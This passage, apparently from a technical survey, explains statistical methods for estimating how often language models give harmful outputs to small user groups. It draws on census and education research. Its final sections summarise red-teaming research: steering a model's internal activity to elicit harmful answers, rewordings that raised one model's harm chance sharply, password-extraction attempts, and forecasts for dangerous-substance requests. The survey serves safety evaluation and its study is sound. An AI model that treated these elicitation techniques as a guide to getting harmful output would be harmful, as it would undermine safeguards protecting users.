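Wakefield and colleagues extend this idea of adding imaginary data, which they call phantom data, to surveys in which people have different chances of selection. They compute a usable variance from the augmented sample, then fit the Fay–Herriot model as usual. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) makes the same kind of repair in the 12 of 300 areas that need it, adding to each area one phantom cluster of households with the average rate of the larger region around it.

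Herlihy and colleagues instead assume that the variance is σ₀²/*n* for every group, with one constant σ₀² estimated from all the data. A group with no observed harmful outputs then no longer gets an estimated variance of zero. Another option is to predict each variance from the size of the group, as statisticians have done for census undercounts. But *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022) points out that the resulting margins of error still tend to be too small, because the calculation ignores the uncertainty in the predicted variances.

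New Zealand's statistics agency skipped direct estimates and instead fitted a model to individual yes-or-no records of whether the census had counted each person. *Small domain estimation of census coverage* (Elleouet, Graham and colleagues, 2022) uses a follow-up survey of 31,600 people, of whom the census had missed 1,203. The agency wanted coverage rates by age, sex, ethnicity, local area and other traits, which can form hundreds of thousands of combinations, so most combinations had nobody in the survey. The model included terms for households, neighbourhoods and local areas. An AI evaluator can also fit a model to individual responses, and then doesn't need to estimate group variances.

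Some evaluators of language models already pool in these ways. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a beta-binomial model for a language model's rate of correct answers in each subdomain. Subdomains of the same larger domain share an average and a strength. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools results across test questions, some repeated more often than others, to decide when further testing is no longer worth its cost.

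### What pooling added in a test on 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues tested partial pooling on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They used a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, to estimate how often Microsoft's small model phi-4 answered each type correctly. Because they had phi-4's answer to every question, they could check these estimates against the true rates. They repeated the sampling a hundred times.

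They also tried adding three facts about each question: whether an earlier model specialised in mathematics answered it correctly, whether a small general model did, and what share of about 2,200 earlier models did. The table gives the typical error in percentage points of accuracy. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Method | With the mathematics model | With the general model | With past difficulty |
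|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| Pooling towards a common average | 8.04 | 8.04 | 8.04 |
| Pooling towards a prediction from the extra information | 7.76 | 7.24 | 6.75 |
| Also correcting the direct estimates with it | 7.53 | 7.14 | 6.06 |
| Also using the task taxonomy | 7.20 | 7.02 | 5.94 |

Pooling alone reduced the error by only 2%. The full method with the best predictor reduced it by 27%, nearly as much as doubling the number of questions, which cut the direct estimate's error to 5.55 points.

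The weight formula explains the weak result for pooling alone. If true accuracy varied between task types by, say, 25 points and the direct estimates had errors of about 8 points, the weight on the direct estimate would be 25²/(25² + 8²), or 0.91. Pooling would then change little, because a common average is a poor prediction for task types that differ so much. At a harmful-output rate of 0.2%, chance error is much larger than the assumed spread between groups, so most of the weight goes to the common average. For a group with a hundred responses, pooling alone then cuts the typical error from 0.45 to 0.18 points. Kawano and colleagues suspect that pooling is more useful for rare outcomes, but neither of their datasets had one.

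A predictor's accuracy on individual questions was a poor guide to how much it improved the predictions. The mathematics model's answers correlated with phi-4's at 0.31 and the general model's at 0.33, yet the general model's average score on each task type improved the predictions far more. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were systematically misleading. Two judges with equal accuracy on individual responses could likewise differ in how well they predict group rates.

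The taxonomy corrected part of this. The 34 task types belong to five benchmarks, and the last row of the table allows for a shared deviation in each benchmark as well as a separate one for each task type:

$$\theta_i = s_i + v_{\text{benchmark}(i)} + v_i$$

If phi-4 does better than predicted on several kinds of algebra, the statistical model raises its estimate for other kinds of mathematics first. It estimates a separate spread for each level from the data, so a level that explains nothing has no effect on the estimates. An evaluator of Arabic dialects could similarly borrow from other regional varieties to estimate the rate for Moroccan Arabic before borrowing from all languages. The taxonomy improved the estimates most where the predictor was worst. In a second study of user ratings, it made the estimates less accurate once the best predictors were in the model.

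For harmful outputs, the counterpart to past difficulty would be how often earlier models produced them for the same groups. Gaps between groups vary widely between models, as the results for Igbo and for Arabic dialects showed, so such a prediction could be badly wrong for a new model. But in a partial-pooling model, a bad predictor leads to a larger σ², which gives the group's own responses more weight. Assigning the old model's rate to the new one doesn't include this correction.

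### Additive effects and interactions

Herlihy and colleagues had earlier used regression to borrow in several directions at once. Among their diabetes patients, the six Hispanic women over 80 share a gender with thousands of others, an age band with hundreds and an ethnicity with others again. The method, which they call structured regression, writes a group's rate as a sum:

$$\mu_a = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{gender}} + \theta_{\text{age}} + \theta_{\text{ethnicity}} + \theta_{a}$$

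The first four terms can be estimated from many patients. The last is the interaction for this combination. Leaving it out would repeat the additive shortcut that failed for page fetches across languages. Estimating it freely would reproduce the direct estimate and all its noise. Herlihy and colleagues keep every interaction term but charge for it. They choose the terms to minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{(\text{predicted}_a - \text{direct}_a)^2}{\text{variance}_a} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

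When λ is zero, the predictions equal the direct estimates. When λ is very large, every term except the first disappears and all groups get the same rate. At values in between, a group gets an interaction term only if its data depart from the sum by enough to outweigh the penalty. The method sets λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to nine tenths of the data, checking it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until each tenth has been used for checking. The regression can also include averages of other recorded facts, such as the number of hospital visits in the past year.

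The system under test predicted which patients would return to hospital within a month and referred the riskiest fifth to extra care. Herlihy and colleagues drew evaluation sets of 5,000 from a much larger file and compared the estimates with the results for the whole file. Structured regression was much more accurate than direct estimation, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older shrinkage methods, which pull every group towards one average, did about equally well overall, although structured regression tended to be best for the small groups. A competing Bayesian regression gave the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

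Simple pooling seems to have done better here than it did for Kawano and colleagues, probably because of differences in the data. Many of the 32 patient groups were tiny, and they seem to have differed less from one another than task types do, so there was more noise to remove and less real variation to lose.

Herlihy and colleagues also used the regressions to test which terms were needed. They detected no differences between groups in the rate at which the system failed to refer patients who did return to hospital. They warn against reading this as equal performance, since the intervals were so wide that the sensible conclusion is that the sample was too small. An evaluator who estimates σ² = 0 for a safety measure should read that result the same way.

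### Local census offices

Census statisticians tried partial pooling on the very assumption that they had relied on in 2000. The Census Bureau ran that census through 540 local offices, and an office's management or the local economy could affect how well it counted people. Malec and Maples (2008), in *Small area random effects models for capture/recapture methods*, kept the effects of the post-strata and added one for each office. The National Research Council's *Coverage Measurement in the 2010 Census* (2009) gives the form of an earlier version. For post-stratum *i* and office *k*, the chance *p* that a census record is correct, or that the census found a person in the survey, follows

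$$\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} = \beta_i + \mu_k + \alpha_{ik}$$

Here β is the national effect of the post-stratum, μ is the office's own deviation, and α is what remains. The model estimates how much the offices vary. If they don't vary, μ and α are zero and the result is the Bureau's synthetic estimate, so the synthetic assumption can be tested against the data. Where an office differs, its estimate falls between the synthetic estimate and the one from its own interviews.

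Finding usable input was the hard part, because most combinations of office and post-stratum had too few interviews for a direct estimate. The survey also sampled whole clusters of blocks, which made its interviews less informative than their number suggested, so Malec and Maples replaced the real sample sizes with smaller effective ones. The National Research Council's panel judged that effects for small areas could substantially improve coverage estimates, but it left open how many such effects a model could support and how to check the model's fit.

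### One spread for everything, or several

With a single σ², the evaluator has to borrow equally strongly everywhere. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, show how this can go wrong in American school tests. The national assessment publishes a group's average score in a state only if at least 62 students from that group took part. In some years, this rule has hidden the scores of American Indian and Alaska Native students in more than 40 states.

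The standard model in Yavuz and Kaplan's comparison lets states differ in overall performance but assumes that the gap between, say, Asian and White students is the same in every state. Dynamic borrowing instead estimates a separate between-state spread for each such effect. The more similar an effect is across states, the smaller its estimated spread and the more the model borrows for it. Yavuz and Kaplan built an artificial student population from published figures, so they knew the true averages, and tried both models on ten states that resembled the country and ten that did not. The errors are in points on a scale where students' scores have a standard deviation of 40.

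| Students sampled in the group | Similar states, standard | Similar states, dynamic | Dissimilar states, standard | Dissimilar states, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 6.8 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 11 to 30 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| More than 30 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Heavy borrowing was far more accurate in near-empty groups, partly because those groups were close to the national average in the artificial population. Dynamic borrowing was more accurate only for groups with more than ten students in the dissimilar states.

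The intervals from dynamic borrowing contained the true average 93% of the time in both sets of states, close to the intended 95%. The standard model's intervals contained it 72% of the time in the similar states and 50% in the dissimilar ones. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in the sample, the standard model's intervals contained the true average 2% of the time, and for American Indian and Alaska Native students in South Carolina they never did. The model had plenty of data on the national gap, so its intervals were very narrow, but that gap did not apply in those states.

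A second test used real mathematics scores from 78 countries. Among countries with enough native and first-generation immigrant students to compare, the gap ranges from 91 points in favour of natives to 96 points in favour of immigrants. For groups of 30 students or fewer, direct 95% intervals were 109 points wide on average. Dynamic borrowing narrowed them to 79 points, and the standard model to an implausible 6. Yavuz and Kaplan then let the standard model's effects vary by country too, with an ordinary prior for their spread, and it performed practically as well as dynamic borrowing. So the improvement comes from allowing the effects to vary. The special prior matters mainly when there are too few areas to estimate the spreads well from the data.

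For harmful outputs, this is a reason not to use the same language effect and spread for every category, since the language gap in page fetches was much larger for harassment than for copyright. A model with a separate language effect for each category could borrow more for one and less for the other, but only if the evaluation covered enough languages to show the difference.

### The outlying group

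The main objection to partial pooling is that a safety evaluator is often looking for the one group that a model treats badly, and shrinkage pulls that group's estimated rate towards everyone else's. Shrinkage does have this effect. Suppose the group's true rate is 2%, ten times the aggregate rate, and the evaluator has 100 of its responses. The pooled estimate averages 0.5%. If the evaluator investigates any group whose estimate exceeds 1%, direct estimation flags this group after at least two failures, which has a 60% chance of happening. Beta-binomial pooling requires at least five failures, which has a 5% chance.

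The usual reply is that total error still falls. If this group is one of a thousand and the other 999 have a true rate of 0.2%, pooling reduces the typical error across all the groups from 0.45 points to 0.09. Direct estimates would also lead the evaluator to investigate about 17 ordinary groups that had two or more failures by chance, while pooling would almost never raise such a false alarm. Even for the outlying group, the loss is smaller than it seems, because its direct estimate was already poor. Its typical error rises from 1.40 to 1.52 points. The loss is more serious for outlying groups of moderate size, whose direct estimates are more reliable. With a thousand responses, pooling raises the typical error from 0.44 to 0.67 points.

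The reply doesn't account for the direction of the errors. Direct estimates can be too high or too low, but pooled estimates are nearly always too low for the groups with the highest harmful-output rates. Total squared error also treats underestimating a risk as no worse than overestimating it by the same amount, which few people responsible for safety would accept.

Estimating σ from the data can make matters worse. If one group has a true rate of 2% and 999 others have 0.2%, the standard deviation of the true rates is only 0.06 percentage points. With that σ, a group's own hundred responses get a weight of 0.016, so two failures among them produce an estimate of 0.23%. The more alike the other groups are, the smaller σ is, and the closer the unusual group's estimate is pulled to the average.

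In *A Random Effect Approach to Protection Against Model Error in Logistic Models*, Malec, Tsay and Huang (2011) modelled how completely the census had counted 112 groups defined by race, age, sex and home ownership. Their model used 87 general terms and one extra deviation for each group. The estimated spread of the deviations was close to zero, so including them changed almost nothing. The groups whose results were furthest from their predictions, such as young Native Hawaiian men and young American Indian men on reservations, were small, and the model pulled their estimates almost all the way back to those predictions.

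They suspected that most groups had no real deviation while a few had large ones, which a single spread cannot represent. So they allowed deviations only in the 16 groups whose difference from the model had a p-value below 0.1. Several estimates then moved noticeably towards the groups' own data. But many of the groups with the largest differences did not pass the test, presumably because a difference in a small group must be very large to be statistically significant. Choosing the exceptions by significance test therefore favours larger groups, which needed the adjustment least.

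The same weakness affects an informal rule that evaluators may find natural, which is to use the aggregate rate unless the group's own data differ significantly from it. With a hundred responses, one failure would leave the estimate at 0.2%, and a second would raise it to 2%. Malec and colleagues compared such a rule with a weighted average in a coin-tossing example. The rule did well when the coin was almost exactly fair and badly when it was slightly unfair, particularly with few tosses. The weighted average reduced that inefficiency.

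A better protection is to assume from the start that a few groups may be extreme. Elleouet and colleagues gave the deviations of New Zealand's 88 local areas a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large deviations much more probable than a normal distribution does. The beta distribution in the running example allows only about one group in 20,000 to have a rate above 2%, so the model almost always treats a few failures as bad luck. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the model needs less evidence to estimate a high rate for a group. This helps little when a group has two failures in a hundred responses, because an ordinary group could also produce them.

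Shrinkage therefore suits an evaluator who needs the best set of estimates for many groups, for instance to calculate the expected amount of harm. Someone searching for a neglected group should also look at the unpooled counts. For a group with two failures in a hundred, the beta-binomial model gives a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 1.2%, which would miss a true rate of 2%. The group's own data give 2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 7%.

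## Testing a borrowed rate and measuring the group directly

A borrowed rate needs a margin of error that allows for differences between groups, and a rare group has too few responses to estimate one. Before paying for new labels, evaluators can try to estimate that margin from data they already have. They can test borrowing on groups whose rates they know, repeat the test with a proxy for harm, compare the rare group's few results with the borrowed rate, and work out how large an error would matter.

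### Hiding a well-measured group

An evaluator can treat a large group as if it were a rare one. The evaluator removes the group's responses, computes its synthetic estimate from everyone else's, and compares the result with the group's direct estimate. Repeating this for each of *G* well-measured groups shows how far borrowing usually misses. Part of each gap is chance error in the direct estimate, so the evaluator subtracts its sampling variance:

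$$\text{average squared borrowing error} \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \left[(S_{-g}-z_g)^2 - d_g\right]$$

Here *S*₋g is the synthetic estimate computed without group *g*, *z*g is the group's direct estimate, and *d*g is the variance of that direct estimate. Suppose twenty groups have 10,000 responses each and rates near 0.2%. Each direct estimate then has a standard error of about 0.045 percentage points. If the typical gap between the synthetic and direct estimates is 0.11 points, the typical borrowing error is √(0.11² − 0.045²), or about 0.10 points.

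This figure is too optimistic for a rare group that differs from the common ones. Nawal and colleagues' results for commercial models with a web tool provide an example. Suppose an evaluator had good data only for English, Chinese and Hindi, and predicted each language's rate of harmful answers from the average of the other two. The errors would be 11.5, 7.2 and 4.3 percentage points, or typically about 8 points. But using the average of all three to predict the rate for Igbo would give 25.3%, 30 points below the actual 55.3%.

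Hiding a very large group can also make borrowing look worse than it is, because the remaining data are less representative of users overall. A more demanding test hides similar groups together, such as all languages with little text on the web. The evaluator can also check whether the errors grow as the hidden groups get smaller. If they do, the average error underestimates the error for the rarest groups.

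### How accurate the reported error is

Partial pooling also uses the group's own responses, so hiding a whole group doesn't test it. The usual alternative is cross-validation within each group, for instance by estimating the rate from four fifths of the group's graded responses and checking the estimate against the rest. The remaining fifth is small, so its average is noisy, and ordinary cross-validation counts that noise as error in the method.

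Kawano and colleagues measured the size of this problem on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They treated the data as traffic from a single service and divided it into 63 domains, one for each combination of 21 language models and three types of conversation. They sampled a tenth of the ratings, about 108 per domain, and tried seven ways to estimate average satisfaction in each domain. Since they had every rating, they could compare each validation procedure's estimate of the error with the true error. The table shows averages over a hundred samples.

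| Validation procedure | True error of the method it chose | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 points | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 points | 4.00 |
| Half the labels held back | 1.56 points | 2.59 |
| A fifth of the labels held back | 1.68 points | 3.54 |

Ordinary cross-validation selected a good method but estimated its error at about 6 points. Nearly all of that estimate was noise in the held-out parts, which had only about 22 ratings per domain. An evaluator who believed the figure might have paid for unnecessary labels.

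The debiased score makes two corrections. The first removes the noise from splitting the sample into parts. The second corrects for sampling error that all the parts share. If a domain's sampled ratings happen to be unusually high, every part tends to be too high, and a method that follows the sample closely looks better than it is. With only the first correction, the score would understate the direct estimate's squared error by that estimate's full sampling variance, and would overstate the squared error of an estimate that uses none of the labels by the same amount. It would therefore be biased against a purely borrowed rate, which uses almost none of the group's labels.

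The score has not been comparably tested on rare harm. A group with no failures has an estimated sampling variance of zero, so the second correction would have no effect on that group unless the evaluator calculated the variance another way.

PRISM also shows why good results in large groups may not carry over to small ones. The domains with the fewest ratings had the lowest satisfaction. This may be partly because people compared several models' answers and continued with the one they preferred, which gave popular models more ratings. Something similar could happen in ordinary use, since people whom a chatbot serves badly may stop using it and leave little data.

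### Artificial populations of responses

Hiding groups works only for groups with enough graded responses. For smaller groups, an evaluator can use a substitute measure of harm that is available for every response, such as an automatic judge's score or whether the model refused.

Suppose a rare group has 20,000 responses in the traffic, and people have graded only 100 of them. The evaluator runs a cheap judge on all traffic and treats the 0.2% of responses with the highest scores as if they were the harmful ones. The group's true rate under these pretend labels is known, say 280 out of 20,000, or 1.4%. The evaluator then borrows a rate in the usual way, from a sample of everyone's responses and the group's mix of cells. If the result is 0.7%, the borrowed rate is half the true one, and the same could happen with real harm.

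How much this reveals depends on how well the substitute tracks real harm. The signals in Griffin's artificial populations for the census were only weakly related to the real coverage errors. In PRISM, scores from a small judge model, GPT-5 nano, correlated at 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the domain averages, because much of the noise in single scores averages out. A weak judge of single responses can therefore still show which groups differ. Scoring all 68,371 responses cost about six dollars.

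But a judge can miss important differences that people see. People rated the responses they chose about 28 points higher than those they rejected, while the judge's scores differed by only about 5 points. An artificial population built from the judge's scores would have hidden most of that difference. Likewise, if a judge fails to flag hateful statements in Arabic, the artificial population will make the model look safe for Arabic speakers.

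Refusal rate is an ambiguous substitute because a high rate can mean that a group asks for more dangerous things or that the model is more cautious with it. An evaluator should try several substitutes and check each one against real labels in the well-measured groups. If the substitutes give very different errors for the rare group, the range of those errors is a more realistic margin than any single result.

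### What a test of equal rates can detect

The evaluator can next test whether the group's own results are compatible with the borrowed rate, for example 0.2%. The evaluator finds the smallest number of failures that the group would reach by chance less than 5% of the time at that rate, and rejects the borrowed rate if the group has at least that many. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

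| Responses from the group | Failures needed to reject 0.2% | Power if the true rate is 0.4% | Power if it is 1% | Power if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6% | 26% | 60% |
| 500 | 4 | 14% | 74% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 21% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 16 | 84% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With a hundred responses, the test has about a 75% chance of missing a rate five times the borrowed one. It needs around 5,000 responses to detect a doubling reliably. Correcting for the group's mix of topics can make detection even harder. If the borrowed rate is 0.70% and the true rate is 2%, the test on a hundred responses needs three failures to reach statistical significance, and its power is only 32%. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore no reason to accept the borrowed rate for a rare group.

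A test across many groups has more power. In the earlier example of a thousand groups with a hundred responses each, a 5% test that counts the groups with two or more failures would detect a spread of 0.2 points in the true rates about three times in four. A positive result would show that the synthetic assumption fails somewhere, but most of the groups with two or more failures would have reached that count by chance rather than because their true rates were very high.

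### How large an error would change the decision

An evaluator doesn't always need to know a group's rate accurately. Suppose a company will not release a model to any group with a harmful-output rate above 1%. If the borrowed rate is 0.2%, the group's true rate would have to be more than five times as high to change the decision, but if the borrowed rate is 0.7%, about 1.4 times as high would be enough.

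$$k = \frac{\text{highest acceptable rate}}{\text{borrowed rate}}$$

The evaluator can compare *k* with the gaps found by hiding groups, the gaps in the artificial populations, and published results. For the American users who stated an ethnicity, GPT-4o's odds of giving harmful help differed by a factor of about 1.2. A margin of five would easily cover that gap, but not the factor of 5.7 between English and Igbo. Griffin made a similar check for the census by asking whether the missing allowance for synthetic bias could reverse the comparison between the raw and adjusted counts.

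The factor also determines how much direct measurement is needed. The next table shows how many responses the evaluator needs for an 80% chance that the group's upper 95% bound will be below a limit of 1%, assuming the borrowed rate is correct.

| Borrowed rate | *k* | Responses needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | About 630 |
| 0.5% | 2 | About 2,000 |
| 0.7% | 1.4 | About 6,000 |

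Direct measurement therefore needs the fewest responses when the borrowed rate is far below the acceptable limit. When the rate is close to the limit, the evaluator may do better to improve the model for that group than to collect 6,000 responses to show that it barely meets the limit.

The limit should be set before anyone sees the group's results. Otherwise, the evaluator can always find a limit that the borrowed rate meets.

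### The cost of measuring the group

By the rule of three, 500 responses from the group with no harmful output put an upper bound of 0.6% on its rate. A bound of 0.2% requires 1,500 such responses, which would take a random sample of 1.5 million if the group supplies one response in a thousand. A company that can identify the group's responses can sample them directly and label only 500 or 1,500. If it also includes these responses in an aggregate rate, it must give them less weight to offset the oversampling.

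Requiring zero failures is strict. A group with a true rate of 0.1%, half the bound, would have only a 22% chance of having no failures in 1,500 responses. An evaluator should therefore plan for a larger sample and allow for a few failures.

Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model costs Pinterest about 95% less per thousand labels than human review. The company labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, and uses that same sample to measure every country and other segment. At 50,000 labels a day, a segment that makes up a thousandth of the sample would get about 50. Collecting 500 would take ten days and 1,500 would take a month, during which the model might change.

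Pinterest oversamples items with high risk scores to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. Every item can be selected, and Pinterest weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the estimate stays essentially unbiased even if the scores are poor. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score as well as to views narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. Using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights.

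A rare group can have this problem even when the settings suit everyone else. Suppose harmful responses in the group's language get low risk scores, so that they have a tenth of the average chance of selection. At a true rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,500 of the group's responses would have a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones. If it contained one, that response would count as ten, and the estimate would be about 0.67%. Any single estimate would be almost useless, even though the estimates would be right on average. Plain random sampling within the group is safer until someone has checked the risk scores for that group.

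Selecting conversations with unknown probabilities is worse, because more data cannot correct the resulting bias. Companies often review conversations after a complaint or an automatic flag. Kawano and colleagues imitated this in PRISM by sampling rejected responses about twice as often as chosen ones, then analysing the ratings as if they came from a random sample. The estimates of satisfaction were too low. As the sample grew, the bias stayed about the same, but the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true value less often.

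The average rating was 81.7 for chosen responses and 54.1 for rejected ones. If 40% of all responses were chosen, such a sample would underestimate average satisfaction by about 3.7 points, whether it held 3,000 or 30,000 ratings. Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove the bias either, since it estimates the judge's errors from the same unrepresentative labels. In a safety evaluation, if reviewers are twice as likely to see a harmful response as a harmless one, a group's true rate of 0.2% will appear to be about 0.4%.

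### Identifying members of the group

Sampling a group directly requires knowing who belongs to it. Companies usually know a user's language and country, but they may not know who is ill, in distress or under 18, and keeping a list of such people would create risks. Pinterest's labelling model, for instance, receives the content and information about it but not users' identities.

An evaluator can use a classifier to identify likely group members, but its mistakes may pull the measured rate towards the aggregate rate. Suppose the group makes up 0.1% of users, and the classifier flags 90% of its members and 1% of everyone else. Only about 8% of the people it flags belong to the group. If members have a harmful-output rate of 2% and others 0.2%, the flagged users' rate will be about 0.35%, because most of them are outside the group. More data would make this estimate more precise but would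 not bring it closer to the group's actual rate.

Members can also volunteer to take part in a study. If they describe themselves accurately, researchers can tell who belongs to the group, but they must still assume that volunteers use the model as other members do. People in a crisis may be especially unlikely to volunteer.

OpenAI notes that labs usually cannot share user conversations with academics or AI safety organisations because the conversations are private. An outside researcher may therefore have to borrow a rate even for a group that the company could measure.

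### Written and simulated prompts

When real conversations are unavailable, evaluators can ask members of the group, or experts who work with them, to write prompts. These can show how often the model fails on each kind of request, but not how often the group makes each kind. Evaluators still need to get that mix from real use, and they have to assume that the written prompts are as difficult as the real ones in the same cell.

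Language models can play the users instead, at much lower cost. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. An AI agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. They also made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the results.

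Simulated users may also exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models' imitations of survey respondents with real answers in two subject areas. The models greatly overstated how well demographic identity predicts people's attitudes, and more capable models made the same mistake. A model asked to write as a member of a rare group may therefore produce a stereotype, and a high failure rate on its prompts could reflect that stereotype rather than the group's experience. Simulated prompts are useful for finding possible failures, but these results give little support for using them to estimate how often those failures occur.

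Replaying real conversations avoids the need to make up users' messages. Williams and colleagues took prompts from conversations with an existing model and generated the next response with a candidate model. In their study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories whose rates changed by at least half. A company could replay a rare group's past conversations to estimate a new model's harmful-output rate before the group uses it. The estimate would cover only the next response, not how members would react to the new model or what they would ask afterwards.

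### Estimating very small probabilities

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator with a hundred prompts from the group can collect far more than a hundred responses by repeating them. Rare-event methods make sampling more efficient because they can estimate the chance that a prompt produces a harmful response without observing many harmful responses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it:

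$$\text{chance of harm} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j\,\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_j)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_j)}$$

Here *h* is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives the same answers once in 10. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001. The estimated rate is therefore 0.05 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time.

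In tests on five small open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling finds. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. With 10,000 ordinary random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

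Even perfect estimates of the risk of a hundred prompts don't reveal the risk of prompts nobody evaluated. If repeated responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, perfect estimates for all hundred prompts give about as much information as 1,000 independent responses (100 / 0.1). At a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much as 200.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. So a precise estimate based on other people's wording may be badly wrong for a group that phrases its requests differently. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators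 of commercial models usually lack, and it relies on a judge to recognise harm.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates even smaller probabilities, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a one in 100 million chance could be split into eight successive steps, each with a one in ten chance. Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one, two or four layers, estimating how often the model's top prediction was a particular word or word fragment. This test is far simpler than judging whether a full answer is harmful.

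The preferred estimator depended on how much underestimates counted relative to overestimates. The new method generally did best when they counted about equally, but an older method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to estimate too high. Other methods often returned exactly zero, the same misleading estimate you would get from a small group with no observed harmful outputs. A safety evaluator who considers a missed risk worse than a false alarm should decide how much worse before choosing an estimator.

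### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

Another approach extrapolates from the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's chance *p* of producing a specified harmful output. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a larger deployment is to produce the harmful output.

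Suppose that one evaluated prompt in a hundred has a chance of harm of at least 0.01%, and one in a thousand has a chance of at least 0.1%. In powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter when the prompts become ten times rarer. A straight line in the score means that the same proportion continues to hold:

| How rare the prompt is | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
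| One in 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.56% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful text or keyword, which is easier to compute than the chance of any harmful answer. The highest risk also differs from a harmful-output rate, which averages over all prompts.

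Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts assume the evaluated and future prompts come from the same distribution, and they leave changes in the distribution to later work. For a rare group, this is the synthetic assumption again, because prompts from everyone stand in for the group's own. If the group sends one prompt in a thousand, an evaluation set of 900 prompts has a 41% chance of containing none from it, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about 90. If those prompts are unusually risky, a line fitted only to other users' prompts will not reflect that risk.

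Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this can make a forecast much too low. In one test, language models had to keep a password secret, and evaluators saw only the mildest type of attempt to extract it. When the deployment consisted of the other types, the average squared error of the forecasts was 13.8, compared with 3.1 when the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same mixture. The method can also fail when both sets of prompts come from the same collection. In another test, which drew both sets from a collection of real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts of the highest risk were too low for all eleven models.

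Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can overcome the problem if the risks of common prompts carry little information about those of rare ones. They instead train the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. In the password test, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. But they tested the trained models only on the kinds of task used in training, so a developer would probably need to train on prompts from the rare group to get the same benefit for that group.

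The alternative is to fit the line to the group's own prompts. The evaluator then only has to assume that the group's future prompts will resemble its past ones. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of how often a prompt would exceed a given risk were off by a factor of about seven on average with 100 evaluated prompts, and about six with 1,000. A hundred prompts from the group are therefore enough for a rough warning, but that error is larger than the gap between English and Igbo.
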